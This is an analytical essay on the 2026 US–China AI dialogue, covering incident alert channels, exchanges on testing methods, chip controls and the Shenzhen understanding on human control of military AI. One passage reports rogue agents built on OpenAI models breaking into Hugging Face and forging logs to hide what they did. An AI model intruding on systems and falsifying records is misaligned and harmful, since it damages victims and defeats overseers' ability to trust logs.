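The scale measures how firm a result is, and a firmer result isn't necessarily more useful. A promise that can be fully verified could concern something trivial, while a well-run telephone line could prevent a war. Governments can also skip a step, for example by installing a telephone line without first endorsing any principle.

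By this measure, almost nobody predicted that the dialogue would produce nothing. Zeng's rhetorical signal would count as a stated principle, and Chen Xia's toothless clauses more or less would too. Sytnik's regular sharing of risk assessments would even count as a working procedure. Most of the forecasters ruled out firm, checkable commitments, which was a fairly safe prediction for two rivals that had held one official meeting on AI in two years. It was less clear whether the dialogue could produce a procedure that officials would use.

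### The argument

The pessimists mostly gave their reasons in single sentences to reporters. Put together, the reasons make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two governments want different things from the dialogue.
2. Each asks for something that the other will not give.
3. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise.
4. So nothing beyond talk will follow.

"Talk" in this argument has to include stated principles, because otherwise the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons would refute it. Its conclusion is therefore that the dialogue will never produce a working procedure or anything firmer.

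The premises alone don't show that little would follow from the dialogue. Two governments could want different things, refuse each other's largest requests and be unable to inspect each other's laboratories, and still do something useful without either asking for anything in return. The argument must also assume that each government will act on AI only in return for something from the other. None of the forecasters stated this assumption, and MacCarthy and Schonander's main reply is that it is false.

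### "The two sides want different things"

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, told Chen that one side sees AI as "a proliferation risk to be contained", while the other sees containment as "an attack on a general-purpose technology". That fits what officials said in May, when Bessent talked about hackers and Guo Jiakun talked about development.

But wanting different things is often a reason to make a deal. At the same summit, Trump wanted to sell aircraft and China was willing to buy some, which led to an initial order for 200 Boeings. Different aims prevent an agreement only when they conflict, or when the work requires both sides to care about the same problem.

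Singer argues that by 2026 the two sides cared about some of the same problems. He expects Chinese models to match Mythos at hacking soon, which would leave China managing dangerous models of its own while still worrying about American ones. Chinese researchers are also now testing for extreme risks, so he thinks recognition of those risks is "no longer one-sided". He concludes that the two governments could now have a "previously impossible" conversation, starting from agreement that the worst dangers are real.

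Singer makes modest claims for the talks. He thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and that there will never be a good time for US–China diplomacy on AI, though some times will be better than others. But his evidence that China had changed comes mainly from a laboratory that tests for biological risks, and that laboratory does not set a Chinese delegation's instructions.

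Other evidence comes from people closer to the government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had asked in January for the official talks to resume, according to AI Safety in China. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so they weren't reacting to it. A source briefed on China's outreach told Chen that Beijing had itself floated a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min.

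In July a source told Reuters that China wanted technical rather than political engagement, according to Quartz. If that was right, Beijing had moved towards what the Americans wanted in 2024. But a week earlier MacCarthy and Schonander had reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top leadership body, which would have made the first meeting more political. Neither report names its source, and Beijing may not have decided. Quartz also reported that China would spend the next month working out which ministries to send.

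By September, Xiao thought the two countries were starting to converge on at least one issue, the importance of AI safety. She pointed out that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries were talking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence. Her Chinese examples were Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

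Some Americans doubt that the Chinese statements are sincere. 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence*, which summarises an article in *The Economist*, reports that the documentation for DeepSeek's V4 model lacked the protective measures American laboratories had adopted. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China makes statements on AI safety to put Americans "in an unfavorable light". He may be right about some of them. But the missing safeguards are evidence about only one company, and a government that worries about its own companies' safeguards has more reason to ask how others test models.

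About two weeks before the summit, three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, travelled to China to make the American case about loss of control, the danger that had seemed most abstract in Geneva, and to seek common ground on it. *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), which they wrote on their return, presented loss of control as a risk the two countries should work together to address. Bessent, who was to lead the American side, did not take this up in his May interviews. Xi called for measures against loss of control two months later, so Beijing was, at least in public, ahead of Bessent on the subject.

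The two governments emphasised different things, but their priorities overlapped enough for a conversation. Whether they overlapped enough for an agreement depends on what each asked the other to do.

### "Each asks for what the other will not give"

Three requests fit this description well. China's largest request was relief from chip controls. It would also have liked access to the best American models, an idea the consultant Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington. Bessent's aim of keeping DeepSeek's tools from criminals implied limits on open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see any pressure for such limits as a "backdoor" attempt to hold back its industry.

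It is much less clear that either government made these requests in May. According to CSIS, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls at the summit. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, suggests that Beijing may have wanted something smaller. She thinks it tolerated the existing restrictions partly because it expected Washington to avoid "sudden, sweeping escalations". Washington could grant that more easily than a demand for Blackwell chips, because it would only have to leave things as they are.

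Trump could not have guaranteed even that, however friendly the talks were, because Congress was considering restrictions of its own. One bill, the MATCH Act, would limit China's access to the semiconductor supply chain. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Chen that the summit was a "crucial window" for Beijing to get the United States to commit to stopping it.

MacCarthy and Schonander, two of the dialogue's best-known supporters, would keep the impossible requests off the agenda: export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. That still leaves room for research on how to make open models safer, a technical problem that neither country has solved. McGuire, one of the best-known sceptics, wants tighter chip controls but agrees that the safety talks should not cover them, and does not think tighter controls would rule out cooperation on safety.

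Their agreement does not bind Beijing, as Geneva showed. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Chen that China probably hoped the United States would separate "AI governance" from "technological containment". An agenda that leaves out chips could help separate the two, or it could look like an American attempt to talk about safety while containment continues.

The premise is true of the requests that would have required the biggest concessions from either side, but not of smaller ones, such as a phone number to call when an AI agent goes wrong, which neither government had refused.

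### Restraint without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to be "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would decide for its own reasons which tests and safeguards it needs, and the two would use the dialogue to compare what they had learned. They want to avoid a bargain, in which each government holds back because the other does, so if one breaks its promise, the other loses its reason to keep its own.

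Before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that its purpose should be a common understanding of AI, not specific negotiated results. Their July article describes how this could work. Technical experts from the relevant agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. They would compare ways of testing models before release and of reducing the risks they found. Either side could also contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. The two sides could discuss red lines and limits on release, but only after a long period of building trust.

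This can work without a bargain. Suppose an American laboratory tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a Chinese laboratory has learned that models do badly on such tests when questions are phrased as an exam but well when they are phrased as requests for help. The American laboratory would want to know this whether or not China restricted any models, because its own test may understate the danger. The Chinese laboratory would lose very little by sharing the finding and has some reason to, since criminals could use a badly tested American model against Chinese targets.

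Their model for any wider understanding is the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Even if both governments would have kept humans in control anyway, the sentence presumably gave each a little reassurance and something to quote if the other changed course.

This is a good reply to the assumption that governments act on AI only in exchange for something, but it applies only to restraint that a government would choose on its own. A country that keeps humans in charge of nuclear weapons loses little if its rival doesn't, whereas one that pauses the training of a powerful model could lose its lead. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended exploring the pace of frontier development in the September talks. Neither government is likely to slow down much on its own, so an agreed pace would need the kind of bargain that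 MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid. Campbell (2026) made a similar distinction that month in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, calling a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but seeing a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

MacCarthy and Schonander expect less from the dialogue than some pessimists do. They reject a binding treaty "or even shared norms" as goals, while McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, America's. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is more than anyone can reasonably hope for from the next phase of talks. They would consider the dialogue a success even if it produced only a regular technical exchange, an outcome Chen Xia would probably call toothless.

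### "Neither side can check"

Sytnik argues that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, and gives this as one reason to expect limited compliance. A China-US Focus article from around the time of the Geneva talks says parallel statements would face "problems of verifying and enforcing compliance" even if both governments made them.

That objection is weaker against MacCarthy and Schonander than it seems. If Washington keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons because it fears its own mistakes, being unable to inspect China's command system gives it no reason to stop. But it still won't know what China does, so parallel restraint can make each country safer from its own errors without making it much more confident that the other country will avoid errors.

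How much checking a promise needs also depends on what the promise is. Three examples are quite different:

- A promise to answer the telephone checks itself. American officials know that China has often failed to pick up the existing military hotline, because they were the ones calling.
- A promise not to attack certain targets is partly checkable, because the victim can look for intruders in its own systems. Some analysts suggested a pledge on AI-enabled hacking modelled on the 2015 agreement in which the two countries renounced stealing trade secrets by computer for the benefit of their companies. The hard part is proving who the intruder was.
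- A promise not to train a certain kind of model is very hard to check, because the training happens inside buildings that the other government cannot enter.

Even good evidence of misconduct may not lead to a response. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data to hackers linked to Beijing. Officials worried that sanctions would hurt the trade deal, according to CSIS. Salt Typhoon was espionage, not a breach of an AI agreement, but the pause suggests that Chinese officials might expect little punishment for breaking such an agreement while trade was going well.

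Blumenthal's distrust and McGuire's doubts about Chinese commitments are therefore strong reasons to doubt any promise to limit training or release, but weaker reasons to doubt promises that a government would gain nothing by breaking. For example, a government that warns its rival about an out-of-control AI agent wants to be believed, because the rival might otherwise retaliate for an attack the government never ordered.

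The main weakness of such warnings is that a government may choose not to give them. If an accident in China never becomes public, Washington won't know that Beijing failed to report it. Ng suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected incidents, which addresses embarrassment as a motive for silence but does less about the wish to hide a secret model or a military operation. China-US Focus considered an AI incident hotline of "questionable value" because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly. A new line will probably fail sometimes too, but it costs so little that this is a weak reason not to install one.

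### Alerts, tests and chips compared

The premises apply very differently to the various agreements the two governments might reach. The table shows what each government would gain and give up under three of them: warning each other of AI incidents, comparing methods for testing models before release, and trading relief from American chip controls for Chinese promises on safety.

| | Incident alerts | Testing methods | Chip relief for safety promises |
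|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gains | Warning of accidents that start in China | Better tests, and some idea of how Chinese laboratories test | Limits on dangerous Chinese models |
| Washington gives up | Secrecy about some American accidents | A little know-how that could help Chinese developers | Part of its lead in computing power |
| Beijing gains | Warning of accidents that start in America | Lessons from laboratories with more powerful models | Better chips or chip-making machines |
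| Beijing gives up | Secrecy about some Chinese accidents | Privacy about how thorough its testing is | Some freedom to build or publish models |
| Must both care about the same danger? | No, but they must agree on what to report | Yes | No |
| Must each check the other? | Only in part | Hardly | Yes |

An alert can be worth sending even if Washington and Beijing value it for different reasons. If a faulty AI agent run by a company in Chengdu started locking hospital records in Ohio, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether the Chinese government was attacking. If Beijing quickly told them what the agent was and how to block it, the hospitals would recover sooner and China would avoid being blamed for an attack. Washington might care mainly about the hospitals, and Beijing mainly about avoiding sanctions or retaliation.

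The two governments would have to settle details such as how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. If the threshold is too low, officials will get so many messages that they ignore them, and if it is too high, no one will use the line until a catastrophe. They would not need to agree on which AI danger is the worst. In September they agreed to set up such a channel, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

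Comparing testing methods looks just as harmless, but it depends much more on shared priorities. If American testers mostly want to know whether a model can help build a biological weapon, while Chinese testers mostly want to know whether it produces politically forbidden text, neither side has much use for the other's tests. The exchange is worthwhile only for dangers that both take seriously, which is why Singer's evidence about Chinese testing for extreme risks is so important.

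Singer compares such tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model can change after release, as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. He thinks the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems. But he would not let them explain which prompts make a model disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields like biology. These limits are sensible, although testers would have to withhold some of the details their counterparts would find most useful. He also wants the US government to consult the companies that build frontier models, so that its officials don't reveal secrets by accident, but to remember that those companies have their own interests.

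Nobody would have much to check in such an exchange. If a Chinese laboratory describes a method that doesn't work, American testers can find out by trying it. A laboratory could describe a good method and never use it, but the American side would still have the method.

Chip relief, by contrast, doesn't require the two governments to care about the same danger. Like the Boeing order, it depends on their wanting different things. But Singer rejects "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out trading better chips for limits on Chinese open models. As with Mallaby's proposal, Washington could hardly check Beijing's promises and could not take back the chips. Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep selling after the next election. Both problems would remain even if Xi feared an AI catastrophe as much as the most worried official in Washington.

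## What the two governments had done by December 2026

The first talks under the May agreement took place on 20 September 2026, almost 18 weeks after Bessent had said that consultations would probably begin within four to eight weeks. Relations over AI were poor for much of that time. Washington shut foreign users out of Anthropic's best models in June and threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July. The media also reported in July that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese models. But most of this was accusation and threat, and the June order applied to every foreign country, so it would be an exaggeration to call the summer a period of mutual retaliation over AI models.

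The quarrels didn't stop the planning either. By July the two sides expected to meet before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The visit may explain the date better than the quarrels do, since it gave officials a deadline to produce something the presidents could announce.

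The plans were still unsettled at the start of September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. It had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It was also worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and it planned to raise distillation, the summer's main grievance. The rest of the agenda was close to Bessent's from May. But a Treasury spokesperson would say only that the two sides "may meet in October".

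By then the Chinese seem to have been more eager for the talks than the Americans. Chen's sources said Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result for the summit to deliver. Singer told her that the Chinese had also expressed concern about whether the United States was regulating its most advanced models enough. They had a new reason for concern, because a week earlier OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers had said that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done.

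### A trade round with AI on the agenda

Chen's sources named two possible leaders for the Chinese side: He Lifeng, the vice premier who negotiates with Bessent on trade, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership body who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. He Lifeng led the delegation, and the AI dialogue began as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, in New York.

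China's Commerce Ministry described that round four days later. Its spokesperson covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesperson mentioned AI in one sentence, saying that the two sides had held their first dialogue on it under the trade consultation mechanism; the Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism. The ministry did not say who attended the AI talks or what they discussed.

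Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges on trade as candid, in-depth and constructive. Officials had used much the same adjectives after Geneva, so they are weak evidence. The American proposal is more informative. The Americans suggested an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

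Fudan University's researchers had expected the trade negotiators to pull the AI talks towards trade. They were right about the setting, but an alert system has nothing to do with tariffs or chips. On the scale of substance, New York produced a first-step result, a meeting, and the United States proposed a fourth-step one, a working procedure.

### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published Beijing's list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI and the matching one from China's cabinet, the State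 Council.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

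The passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together, which they clearly had not done in May. "Risks and benefits" could cover both Bessent's worry about hackers and Guo Jiakun's interest in development, but neither text mentions non-state actors or development. Both also omit chips, open-weight models, distillation and self-regulation by laboratories.

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this. When a reporter asked about the name on 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson politely implied that China had not agreed to it. According to China Military Online, the spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that everyone could keep discussing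 the matter and look for consensus.

The disagreement may matter a little when officials write rules for the incident channel. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than any human. If only a system like that could cause an "SI incident", a faulty but fairly ordinary agent that broke into a hospital's computers would not count. The White House seems to use the term for AI in general, so both governments probably have the same range of incidents in mind.

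The difference over dates is even smaller. "By November", unlike "in November", would have allowed the October meeting that the Treasury had mentioned.

Beijing listed AI only seventh among its eight results, but neither government's main summit documents in May had mentioned AI at all.

### What would count as an incident

In September the two governments promised a channel but did not publish who would answer it or when to use it. Stan notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. As of 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*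 (2026).

The most detailed public ideas about the channel came from the Chinese side. After the summit, Yuyuantantian, an account linked to CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in their November AI talks"). The account had attacked American proposals for "control" in August, but now wrote that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months before. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

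It suggested that the two governments could make progress in three areas. They could agree on a common way to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They could also settle the rules of the incident channel: which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. Finally, they could place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

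Those rules could determine whether Washington calls Beijing after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead, the American proposal would have required officials in Washington to decide first whether the intrusion threatened national security. They might have decided that it didn't if the agents had only copied some files from one company. Under Yuyuantantian's approach, the escape would have been reason enough to call Beijing, whatever the damage.

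A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know. The break-in happened in July, but OpenAI and the researchers did not give the number of agents until late August. If a company needs weeks to understand what its agents have done, or keeps quiet about it, its government will have no warning to send through the channel when one would help most. So each government needs a quick way to hear from its own laboratories, and neither September text mentions one.

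There may also be some overlap with military channels. Xinhua's list ends with a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If AI software caused a military drone to malfunction, officials would need to know which of the two lines to use.

The channel was therefore a promise to reach the fourth step, and by mid-November there was no public evidence that the governments had reached it. Chen Xia, the columnist who predicted "toothless" clauses, could fairly describe the September text that way. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America made a more accurate prediction. She told Chen before the talks that outcomes would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important start. Whether the pessimists' stronger claim, that nothing beyond talk would follow, proves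 right depends on whether anyone finishes the channel.

### What Bessent wanted in November

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a New York dinner held by the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

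Bessent's aim in November was broader than his aim in May of keeping models from non-state actors. Xiao Qian had stressed the danger of a misunderstanding between governments, which Bessent had previously ignored. Comparing tests was close to the recommendations made by Singer and by MacCarthy and Schonander. Bessent's tone towards China had also changed. In May he wanted to "roll out" American best practices to the world, and in November he wanted to exchange best practices. He may have been suiting his words to an audience that favours good relations with China, but the new wording was more compatible with Cai Cuihong's condition that exchanges on testing be reciprocal.

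The only clear overlap between Bessent's list and Yuyuantantian's is incident alerts. A common way of grading risks could fit into an exchange on testing, since testers have to decide which results are alarming. A wider framework with more countries would be much harder for Washington to accept. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan). So the two governments had part of an agenda, the second step on the scale, but had not published a joint one.

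At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie Feng asked for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* ("Bessent: US to focus on 'superintelligence' in talks with China during Shenzhen APEC meeting", 2026). He also repeated the presidents' formula of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and *duideng*, which can mean either "reciprocal" or "on an equal footing". This ambiguity probably explains why the Russian version of Guo's September remarks has "equality" where Beijing's English texts have "reciprocity".

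Two events on 16 November could have soured the next meeting: the new American rule on chips and rented computing power, and a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Asked whether the declaration would affect the presidents' meeting, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines or forming "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting (Yicai).

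### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November while attending a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They held hands and briefly hugged, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

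- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The three versions set different rules. Some warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for the crew, which the first version would seem to forbid and the other two probably would not. If a general orders an offensive and then lets a swarm of drones choose its own targets, the third version permits it because a human launched the operation, but the drones are making military decisions that the first version reserves for people. Bessent also did not define "involved", much as the 2024 statement did not define "human control".

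The understanding is broader than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons because it also covers conventional forces. It is also less precise, and it was made public in a television interview rather than an agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) said that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published the same evening, reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's statement, but it is Xi's own proposal and does not mention military decisions. The article does report that the two sides agreed on an action plan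 for constructive strategic stability, so it does not leave out agreements altogether.

The omission matters because an official Chinese summary in 2024 did include the point about nuclear weapons. The White House had also announced in September that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", but Beijing continued to use "AI" in its own text. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into a specific commitment. Or Xi may have agreed in the room but preferred not to publicise a limit on his armed forces, particularly with Russia watching. The Chinese statement of 19 November doesn't settle the matter, though a later one could.

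If Bessent's account is right, the two governments agreed on a common principle in Shenzhen, the third step on the scale. In their public statements that month, they shared a looser principle, that people should stay in control of AI.

### Who wanted limits?

In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times). These positions look like the reverse of the usual account in May, in which Washington wanted limits and Beijing wanted development.

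Trump's later remarks are less of a reversal than they appear. Bessent had wanted to limit who could obtain powerful models, but even in May he did not want to limit what American companies could build, and Trump's remarks are consistent with that. Trump was also objecting to worldwide rules, and he had just agreed to a channel between the two countries for incidents.

Xi asked for human control but did not name anything a Chinese laboratory would have to stop doing. China had also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages new regulation aimed specifically at AI, at a G20 meeting in the United States around the start of September. Chen calls this a rare case of the two governments agreeing on technology. China's signature is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing had become the champion of strict rules.

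The disagreement seems to have been mostly about whose models the limits would affect. Washington worried about Chinese models that criminals could download, while Beijing worried about American models that were more capable and, in its view, perhaps too lightly regulated. Yuyuantantian had insisted in late August that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries. Each government could therefore sincerely ask for more safety while having mainly the other country's companies in mind.

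### The session promised for November

It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue's first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. (The September texts refer to the "next" exchange, so New York evidently counted as the first.) Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department but did not name it (Wallstreetcn). The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation in 2024, so her answer may mean that another ministry is now responsible for the dialogue, or she may have been avoiding the question.

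On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese business magazine Caixin still said that the next dialogue was set for November. The caption is weak evidence, because an editor could have copied the date from the September announcement. Officials may also have treated their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. According to ifeng's report of the New York dinner, Bessent planned to consult the Chinese on AI during the Shenzhen summit. But neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks to CNBC mentions a session of the dialogue or names a delegation for one.

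Trump and Xi expected to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting that year. They could use it to say who would answer the incident channel or to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, but trade would also take up their time. AsiaOne reported that they still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what would happen to their tariff truce.
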